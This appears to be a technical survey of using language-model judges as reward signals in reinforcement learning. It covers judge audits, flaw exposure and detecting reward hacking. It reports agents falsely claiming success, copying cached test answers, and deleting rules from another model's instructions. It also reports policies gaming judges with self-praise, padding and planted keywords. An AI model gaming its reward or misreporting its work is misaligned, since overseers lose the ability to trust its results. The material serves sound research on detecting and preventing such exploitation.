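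During training, a model's predictions took the place of those labels. The creators of MACHIAVELLI used DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict how harmful each action was, and lowered the agent's estimate of an action's value if the prediction passed a threshold:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[harm(s, a) > threshold]

Q is the agent's estimate of the game points that will follow action a in scene s. The bracketed term is 1 for an action flagged as harmful and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This early method is similar to the turn-level judge, but it adjusts the agent's estimates rather than the reward.

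Mujtaba and colleagues compared this agent with others on ten games. They scaled the harm figures so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with the harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered by harm classifiers | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |

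The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level and reduced points by 7%. The paper's own method, steering an already trained agent, lowered harm slightly further but reduced points by nearly half. However, steering lets users change which harms the agent avoids without retraining it.

The more recent *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose judge and has a single model play every participant in a conversation. The researchers first tried this in SOTOPIA, where GPT-5 scored each participant on seven criteria at the end of the conversation, and the combined score was the whole reward. They could not use GRPO's group comparison, because speakers in one conversation are not independent attempts at the same task. The trained Qwen2.5-7B did better than the original model on the training criteria and on five new ones, such as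 willingness to compromise, but a GPT-5 model also did this grading.

They then turned to Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Winners received a reward of 1 and losers 0, with a 25% cut for players eliminated early. One side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so the winners were rewarded even for poor turns. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 check whether each turn was natural, showed some reasoning, followed the format and avoided faults such as repeating the instructions. They set the reward to zero for any turn that failed.

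They also began with imitation of expert games and stopped training when too many turns failed the check. Training collapsed into reward hacking without these measures, but with them the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Surviving werewolves had concealed their identity more often than eliminated ones (59% against 35%). This suggests that concealment helped them survive, but it doesn't show whether training made concealment more common.

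### What to show the judge

A judge of a negotiation needs to know what each speaker wanted. In one conversation in *One Model, All Roles*, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples, a buyer wants to pay $1.50, and the seller offers $1.80 for a bulk order. A judge that sees only the transcript could read the offer as either a good or a bad result. The setup can show the judge both private goals, as long as the policy sees only its own.

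The judge also needs the steps that led to the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct sessions at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty sessions, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the matching correct sessions equally often because their requests and replies were identical.

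Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct sessions that the judge flags from the share of faulty sessions that it flags. By this measure, the judge scored 0 when it saw only the reply, and 0.69 when it saw every step but had to assess only the reply. Telling it to check each step raised the score to 1.00.

For long tool sessions, *AgentEvolver* (2025) also gives the judge a reference solution, saved when an agent first explored the environment. Even a full transcript may leave out what the judge needs, because it records what the agent and the environment wrote rather than the environment's actual state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing any informative output.

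### The key that stayed in the bag

Suppose an agent in a text game is carrying an iron key and a brass key, and must return the brass one to the lighthouse keeper who lent it. The agent types "give key to keeper". The game transfers the iron key but prints only "The keeper takes the key." The agent then reports that it has returned the brass key, although the game's stored state still lists that key in the agent's bag.

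Nothing in the transcript contradicts the report, so a judge that reads only the transcript gives a reward of 1, while a judge that also sees the state gives 0. The table shows what GRPO would do with four attempts at this task. In the last column, the judge also subtracts half a point for a false report.

| Where the brass key is | Agent's report | Advantage, transcript only | Advantage, state only | Advantage, both |
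|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the keeper | Returned | +0.87 | +1.50 | +1.39 |
| In the bag | Returned | +0.87 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| In the bag | Not returned | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| In the bag | Not returned | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

If the judge sees only the transcript, training reinforces the false report as strongly as the real success and discourages the two honest ones. If it sees only the final state, the false report no longer earns as much as the real success, but it is still treated like an honest admission. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a real case in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver some audio clips. In one run the agent apologised, and in another it claimed a result it had not delivered. Both runs received full reward because the checking program tested only the final state.

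Real agents often make false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent wrongly claimed success in nearly half of its failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, the share was 3%, but those tasks also differed in other ways.

Advani then asked five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, to tell false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, and giving them the full task specification did not help. They also tended to rate false claims of success as more complete than honest admissions of failure. An agent trained with these ratings as its reward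 would learn to claim success. These judges are older than the current leading models, so newer ones may do better.

Giving the judge more records may not be enough. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read the transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also had the server's complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on clean sessions. *Claw-Eval* therefore uses a program for every criterion that can be written as a rule and a judge only for the others. In the brass key example, a program can look up where the key is, and the judge then only has to decide whether the report matches.

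An agent may reach a correct final state by a forbidden route, such as reading a cached answer, so checking the final state alone is not enough. Advani cites work that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark.

### Judging a simulated environment in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a policy to play the environment instead of the agent. The policy reads the session so far and the agent's latest action, such as a terminal command, and predicts what the environment will return. It covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones. The real sessions were recorded, so the judge can compare each prediction with the environment's real response.

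The judge scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- format
- factuality
- consistency with earlier turns
- realism
- quality, meaning that nothing important is missing and nothing is padded

The rubric reward is the sum of the five rubric scores, so it runs from 5 to 25. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward is 0. Some of the data also comes with a program that checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25.

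The Qwen team combined the rubric and the rule-based check "at 9:1". The ratio concerns these two signals, not the five criteria, which count equally. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no formula for combining them. The natural reading is a weighted average:

r = 0.9 × rubric + 0.1 × rule

On this reading, a prediction with a rubric reward of 18 gets 18.7 if it passes the program's check and 16.2 if it fails. Passing the check adds 2.5 points, and each extra point on a criterion adds 0.9, so a policy could make up for a failed check by gaining three points across the criteria. The ratio might instead describe how often training used each signal, since only some of the data had a checking program.

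No model could predict every detail of a real session, so the judge applies a different standard to each kind of content.

| Content | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the session | Exact match | The text of a file the agent wrote earlier |
| Already there before the session | Right format, plausible | The version of an installed program |
| Different on every run | Valid format and range | A timestamp or process number |

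Without these distinctions, the judge would mark down a sound prediction for giving the wrong process number.

The policy writes out its reasoning before its prediction. Code extracts the prediction from between fixed tags and passes only that to the judge, so self-praise in the reasoning cannot raise the score. However, the policy also learned to put assurances that the operation had gone well in the prediction itself, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions there. To counter this, the Qwen team relied on the checking programs and on the exact-match standard, which gives such additions no credit in content that the session determines.

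The Qwen team also tried two other rewards. In one, the judge decided whether the policy's prediction or the untrained model's was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the yes-or-no reward carried little information and the judge was inconsistent when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This reward barely worked, partly because a near-perfect prediction gave the judge no basis for a decision. The team gives no figures for either result. Both results concern the form of the reward, so they are not evidence that 9:1 is better than another ratio.

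Training collapsed quickly when the team used several turns from the same session as separate examples, because those examples shared a long opening. So the team kept only one turn from each session.

Over 440 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller of two models improved from 2.81 to 3.10 on consistency and from 2.03 to 2.26 on factuality, which remained its weakest criterion. These scores use the same rubric as the reward. Scores on separate tests, graded mainly by programs, also rose from 48.2% to 57.3% for the smaller model and from 60.0% to 67.1% for the larger. The gains on these tests come from all of training, including two stages before reinforcement learning.

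The larger model then served as the environment for training another agent in 4,000 simulated workplaces. The agent's score on the *Claw-Eval* benchmark rose from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with a rise to 66.7 when a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the workplaces. The gains depended on giving the simulator a detailed starting state. A simulated environment also makes it harder to check who has the key, because there may be no stored record. If the simulator mistakenly writes that the keeper has the brass key, a judge that relies on the simulator's text will accept the agent's claim.

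## Testing the judge before training

A judge may score tens of thousands of answers in one training run, and the policy tends to repeat whatever the judge accepts by mistake. Researchers can measure many of these mistakes before training by testing the judge on a few hundred answers they have labelled themselves.

### The audit in order

1. Sample answers from the starting policy, on the kind of prompts it will train on.
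2. Label a few hundred of them as correct or wrong, by hand or with a rule.
3. Run the judge on them with the same instructions and settings as in training. Calculate the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts).
4. Test whether an answer's position, length or author affects the verdict.
5. Repeat the audit on data that nobody used to tune the judge's instructions.

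The answers used to test a judge should come from the policy, because the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The test should therefore measure error rates separately for hard and easy prompts.

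Suppose researchers label 500 answers from a policy that is right 30% of the time.

| Label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (150) | 135 | 15 |
| Wrong (350) | 70 | 280 |

The true-positive rate is 135/150, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 70/350, or 20%. With a sample of this size, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 16% to 24%. The judge agrees with 83% of the labels, only 13 percentage points more than a judge that rejected everything would.

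Language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while rules that match answers mostly reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

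The labels need checking too. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found 2,821 cases in which a program passed the tests used for training but failed a larger set. A closer audit confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.6% of them. Researchers should therefore read some of the cases where the judge and the labels disagree before concluding that the judge is wrong.

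Bad labels can do lasting damage when a system is optimized against them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise its test scores. A software bug had labelled some unlawful contracts as acceptable, so the second model lost points when it correctly noticed missing tax clauses. The first model then deleted the tax rules from the second model's instructions.

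The audit should also count replies that contain no readable verdict. In an early version of Wahi's system, the rewriting model replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving scores. The program that read the judge's replies silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for each one. Because 3 was closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

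### Position, length and authorship

Researchers can test a judge for position bias by showing it each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position twice. To test for length bias, they can adapt Li and colleagues' padding test by adding true but irrelevant sentences to wrong answers and checking whether the false-positive rate rises.

Self-preference is harder to isolate. The obvious test compares the judge's false-positive rate on wrong answers from its own model with its rate on equally hard wrong answers from other models. But a higher rate on its own model's answers may come from shared gaps in knowledge rather than a preference for their style. Having a third model reword the answers helps separate these causes, because it hides the style and leaves the errors in place.

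The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Zhang cites work by Mahbub and Feng in which disguising the authorship reduced self-preference at first, but removing more of the stylistic differences brought it back. In another study, models were more lenient towards actions when the layout of the conversation presented the actions as their own, but not when they were simply told the actions were theirs. Zhang also told judges that they had written the code they were assessing and found no sign that this made them judge it more leniently. The test should therefore present answers exactly as training will.

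Judges have other biases that these three tests miss. One judge in Wahi's study gave a program that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while an expert gave it 1. Another judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

### Fresh data and hidden answers

Tuning a judge's instructions on a small labelled set can make the judge look much better than it is. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched the human ones on 12 of 15 items (80%) from a larger suite. With the same instructions, it matched the reference scores on 28 of the full suite's 54 items (51.9%). If the full suite included the 15 items and the judge gave them the same scores again, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

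Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The lower figure therefore mostly measures agreement with another model.

Wahi also found that rewriting the rubric hardly helped. Over four rounds of stricter definitions and added checks, agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. This change is easy to make and worth trying, but it produced only five more matches than the previous round and three more than the original instructions.

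Agents can also find the answers to a test. On a contract-analysis test, agents with access to files scored 100% by copying the expected answers from cached results of earlier runs. Without the files and tools, the same setup scored 68.1%. The pattern held across six test suites, where scores without the files and tools ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

A mistake in the test exposed the agents' cheating. One case required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent doing the analysis honestly would report this, yet they passed the case. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These systems rewrote instructions and did not train weights, but a policy that can read its environment's files could learn to cheat in the same way.

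### Random and systematic error

An error is random if, once we know whether an answer is correct, nothing else about the answer affects the chance of a mistake. In that case

expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × accuracy

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. With the judge from the table, a policy with 30% accuracy earns 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 on average, and one with 50% accuracy earns 0.55. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better policy still earns more.

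Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its length or format, and they can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose the judge is more likely to accept long answers, and accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A policy that writes long answers with 30% accuracy then earns 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.71, which is more than the 0.55 earned by the policy that writes short answers with 50% accuracy.

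For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the policy improves if the judge's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds its false positive rate (FPR), though more slowly than with a perfect judge. It also predicts that the policy drifts if the two rates are equal and gets worse if the TPR is lower.

Experiments broadly agree, but the type of mistake also matters. In programming tests with TPR − FPR fixed at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. Policies trained without judge errors scored 20.8. One possible reason for the difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a policy with 10% accuracy, if the judge accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the average advantage of a correct answer is 0.89 higher than that of a wrong one. If the judge accepts 90% and 60%, the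 gap is only 0.62, because rewarding so many wrong answers raises the standard deviation.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed some test results while training Qwen3-8B to write programs. When they reversed the results for 20% of the groups of answers, the model's score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score with correct results, and at 30% it fell by about 2 points, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

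Systematic errors have less predictable effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals, using an exact checker with deliberate faults. In one case the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular polite opening word, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a checker without faults. When the accepted word was instead the name of a programming language, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had started writing imitation code and inventing the code's output in order to use the word.

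A trigger's effect depends on what comes with it, which Egashira and colleagues measure by averaging the true advantage, calculated from correct labels, over all the answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded.

The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm training. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side. Limiting this tolerance to one side halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to guess consistently high or low. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

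Systematic faults don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang trained models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policy scored only 0.20 points below one trained with about a hundred tests per task, and the gap was almost certainly below 0.75. The share of wrong programs that earned rewards did not grow over 400 steps. A wrong program that passes one task's tests probably won't help on other tasks, whereas a phrase that fools a judge may work on any task.

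Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and could predict from them which tasks would get false rewards. A task's error rate in this sample had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards later given on that task.

### How well agreement predicts training

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's accuracy matters in practice. They screened 52 models as judges, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. They measured the judges against verdicts from three more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also graded the trained policies.

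The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard medical questions. F1 combines the share of the judge's accepted criteria that the reference also accepts with the share of the reference's accepted criteria that the judge also accepts.

| Judge | F1 agreement with references | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
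| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Agreement helped identify the weakest judge but could not rank the others. Small gaps may also be due to chance, since the researchers did not repeat the runs under controlled conditions. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the references. On one set of medical questions, it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper choice saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the mixed medical questions.

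These results are less reassuring than the title suggests. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well policies trained with it performed. Grading costs kept them from training any policy with the three references, so nobody knows whether the references would have produced better policies. The study measured the natural mistakes of off-the-shelf judges on rubric criteria by comparing them with other models. It did not inject errors or specifically test for flaws that a policy could exploit. The only human check was by two experts, who reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors.

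The researchers also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, but the policies' own answers changed considerably during training. On the legal and financial questions, average length grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge supplied the reward. The extra text could be useful detail or padding.

The Qwen3 8B judge is the clearest warning that good agreement does not guarantee successful training. Its agreement was as good as Gemma 4 26B's, but the policy trained with it ended up far worse than before training. Self-preference cannot be the whole explanation, because policies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with this judge also finished below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause.

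### Which flaw the policy will find first

An audit may turn up several kinds of wrong answer that the judge often accepts. Some of them may be harmless because the policy never writes them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both considerations in a flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × sampling rate × false-positive rate

The sampling rate is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the flaw, and the false-positive rate here is the share of those flawed answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of flawed answers that the judge rewards per step at the start of training.

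Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If a flaw appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). If another flaw appears in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. The policy should learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

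Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct, and fake system messages. They measured false-positive rates by giving each judge one example of each kind on 471 problems. The judges had a reference answer and were usually reliable on ordinary answers. One had an accuracy of 0.967, averaged over correct and wrong answers, but accepted one kind of unsupported claim 90% of the time.

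The untrained policy produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with empty ones. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every kind appeared at every level. They then measured the new sampling rates and recorded the exposures before training began.

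The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps on hard or easy problems, with seven judges across the runs. The judge was the only source of reward. An exact checker, hidden from the policy, showed when wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of these runs. In each of the 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, although in five of them that flaw had neither the highest sampling rate nor the highest false-positive rate. Four further runs repeated earlier ones with one flaw blocked by a rule, and six used policies with only two planted flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

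| Runs with exploitation | Named by exposure | By false-positive rate alone | By sampling rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 36 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 of 4 with one flaw blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 of 6 with two planted flaws | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every flaw that took hold first in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. Exploitation also started earlier for flaws with higher exposure, at a step roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. The researchers' formula predicts that the first flaw in the example above would take hold around step 90, with a likely range of about 50 to 170. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. The policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three.

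Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. The runner-up had a higher false-positive rate than the first flaw in four runs, and in three of them it later replaced the first flaw, even though its exposure had been between 0.89 and 1.46. The second flaw in the example could do the same, so fixing only the first would be a mistake.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Some flaws had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems and still did not spread. On hard problems, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds of all answers, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

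A flaw also has to do better than the policy's average answer. If q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the total push towards a flaw per step is roughly

push = answers per step × sampling rate × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Without the first factor, this is what Lyu and colleagues call the expected-advantage score.

Here are the two flaws from the example, with q at 0.20 for hard prompts and 0.64 for easy ones.

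| Flaw | Rewards per step | Push on hard prompts | Push on easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled 2%, accepted 60% | 3.1 | +5.1 | −0.4 |
| Sampled 0.5%, accepted 90% | 1.2 | +2.2 | +0.7 |

On easy prompts, training discourages the first flaw because honest answers earn rewards more often. A flaw's reward rate relative to other answers also explains the one failed prediction in the runs with a blocked flaw. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for all answers, so training did little to reinforce it. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, but comparing advantages within one source gave similar figures.

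### Limits of the exposure test

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small policy, short runs and problems with whole-number answers. It also depends on planted flaws. In three control runs without them, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The planting was designed to make the sampling rates vary widely, which probably helped exposure beat the false-positive rate. In ordinary training, most sampling rates may be too close to zero to measure.

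Newer judges also have fewer of these flaws, but some still have them. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 84.7% of problems, though it accepted each other kind of bad answer on at most 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind, including the lone symbol, on at most 1.5%.

A flaw that the policy rarely produces can still matter in a long training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers per policy, which could easily miss a flaw that appears in 0.02% of answers. Over 10,000 steps of 256 answers, the policy would produce that flaw about 500 times even if it never became more common. Policies can also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

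The exposure calculation covers only flaws on the list. A practical way to extend the list before training starts is to read the wrong answers that the judge accepted in the audit, such as the 70 in the first table.

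## Recognising when the policy exploits the judge

An audit before training can miss flaws, so researchers also have to monitor the training run. The sign of exploitation is that the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers cannot detect this from the score alone, because it also rises when training succeeds.

### What a score is made of

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score J into three parts:

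J = q + B + ε

Here q is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias towards features unrelated to quality, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking is a period of training in which average B rises while average q stays level or falls.

Suppose the averages in a run look like this. The noise is close to zero when averaged over many answers.

| | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
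| Bias | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Judge's score | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In the first 200 steps, the score rises by 0.12, of which 0.10 reflects a real improvement in quality. In the next 200, the score rises by 0.13 while quality falls by 0.05. In an ordinary run, researchers see only the score (bottom row), which rises at almost the same rate throughout.

The forum post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* mentions the less common case in which the score falls while quality improves, because the reward penalises good behaviour.

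### The rise and fall of the gold score

Researchers had often noticed this pattern before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully. The paper studied reward models, not prompted judges. Collecting human labels at every stage was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the gold labels. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices in 100,000 pairs of answers.

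They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its probabilities depart from the original ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

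d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

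Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n, so no single KL value can be used as a warning threshold for every method. Adding a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

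Their analysis also explains why noise alone would not normally produce the fall. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score:

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ε))

When quality has three times the variance of the noise, each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of 0.75 points in quality. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but quality still rises with the score. A falling gold score therefore points to a systematic bias, or to noise with a more unusual distribution.

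*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. However, the gold labels behind the curves of Gao and colleagues came from a model in the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. A prompted judge has different faults, so its curve may peak at a different point or decline more abruptly.

### CHERRL, a judge with a planted bias

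Wang and colleagues made the bias measurable by adding it themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and this is the clean score. A second judge looks for a single planted feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy trains on the combination:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × feature

The researchers log both parts, so they can see at every step how much of the reward comes from the bias. They planted four biases, one per run:

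- lexical, for particular words
- tone, for phrases that wish the reader well
- self-praise, for answers that commend themselves
- format, for a particular three-part structure

They tried each on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations, for eight settings in total. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

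Hacking appeared in all of the eight cases except two: the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those kinds of answer for the policy to discover them by chance in the time available. That is plausible for tone, since a kind wish fits naturally at the end of medical advice but not at the end of most other answers.

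They dated the start of hacking to the point where the average gap between the reward and the clean score reached a threshold and the feature was also common among answers with a reward of at least 0.99. They tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the feature's frequency (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers earn it. They used the most common date among the twelve combinations as the reference onset.

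| Setting | Onset (step) | Range over the twelve combinations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The frequency condition is easier to meet than it looks because the bonus lifts an answer with a clean score of 0.5 into the same top group as a nearly perfect one. The group then fills with answers that have the feature. The onsets are best read as consistent markers for comparing runs.

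### Why some biases surface early

The odds ratio in the last column shows whether the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. The researchers calculated it from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. Suppose 10 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, and 17 of 100 poor ones do. The odds are 10 to 90 for good answers and 17 to 83 for poor ones, so the odds ratio is (10/90) / (17/83), or about 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

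Biases with higher odds ratios generally surfaced earlier, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.83. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on quality discourages features that accompany poor answers but makes those that accompany good answers more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. The exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues does not account for this, because it counts how often the judge rewards a flaw at the start but ignores the quality of the answers that contain it.

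However, there were only six runs, and the two with self-praise had both the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets, so some other property of self-praise could explain the late onsets. The pattern did persist in representative runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Once hacking had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the kind wishes in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%. With any of the three bonuses, the format feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30%. Researchers therefore have more time to notice an exploit that is hard for the policy to produce.

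### The loss on benchmarks

The planted biases lowered performance on the skill each run was meant to teach. The first column below gives scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for models trained on VerInstruct. The second gives HealthBench scores for models trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
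| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
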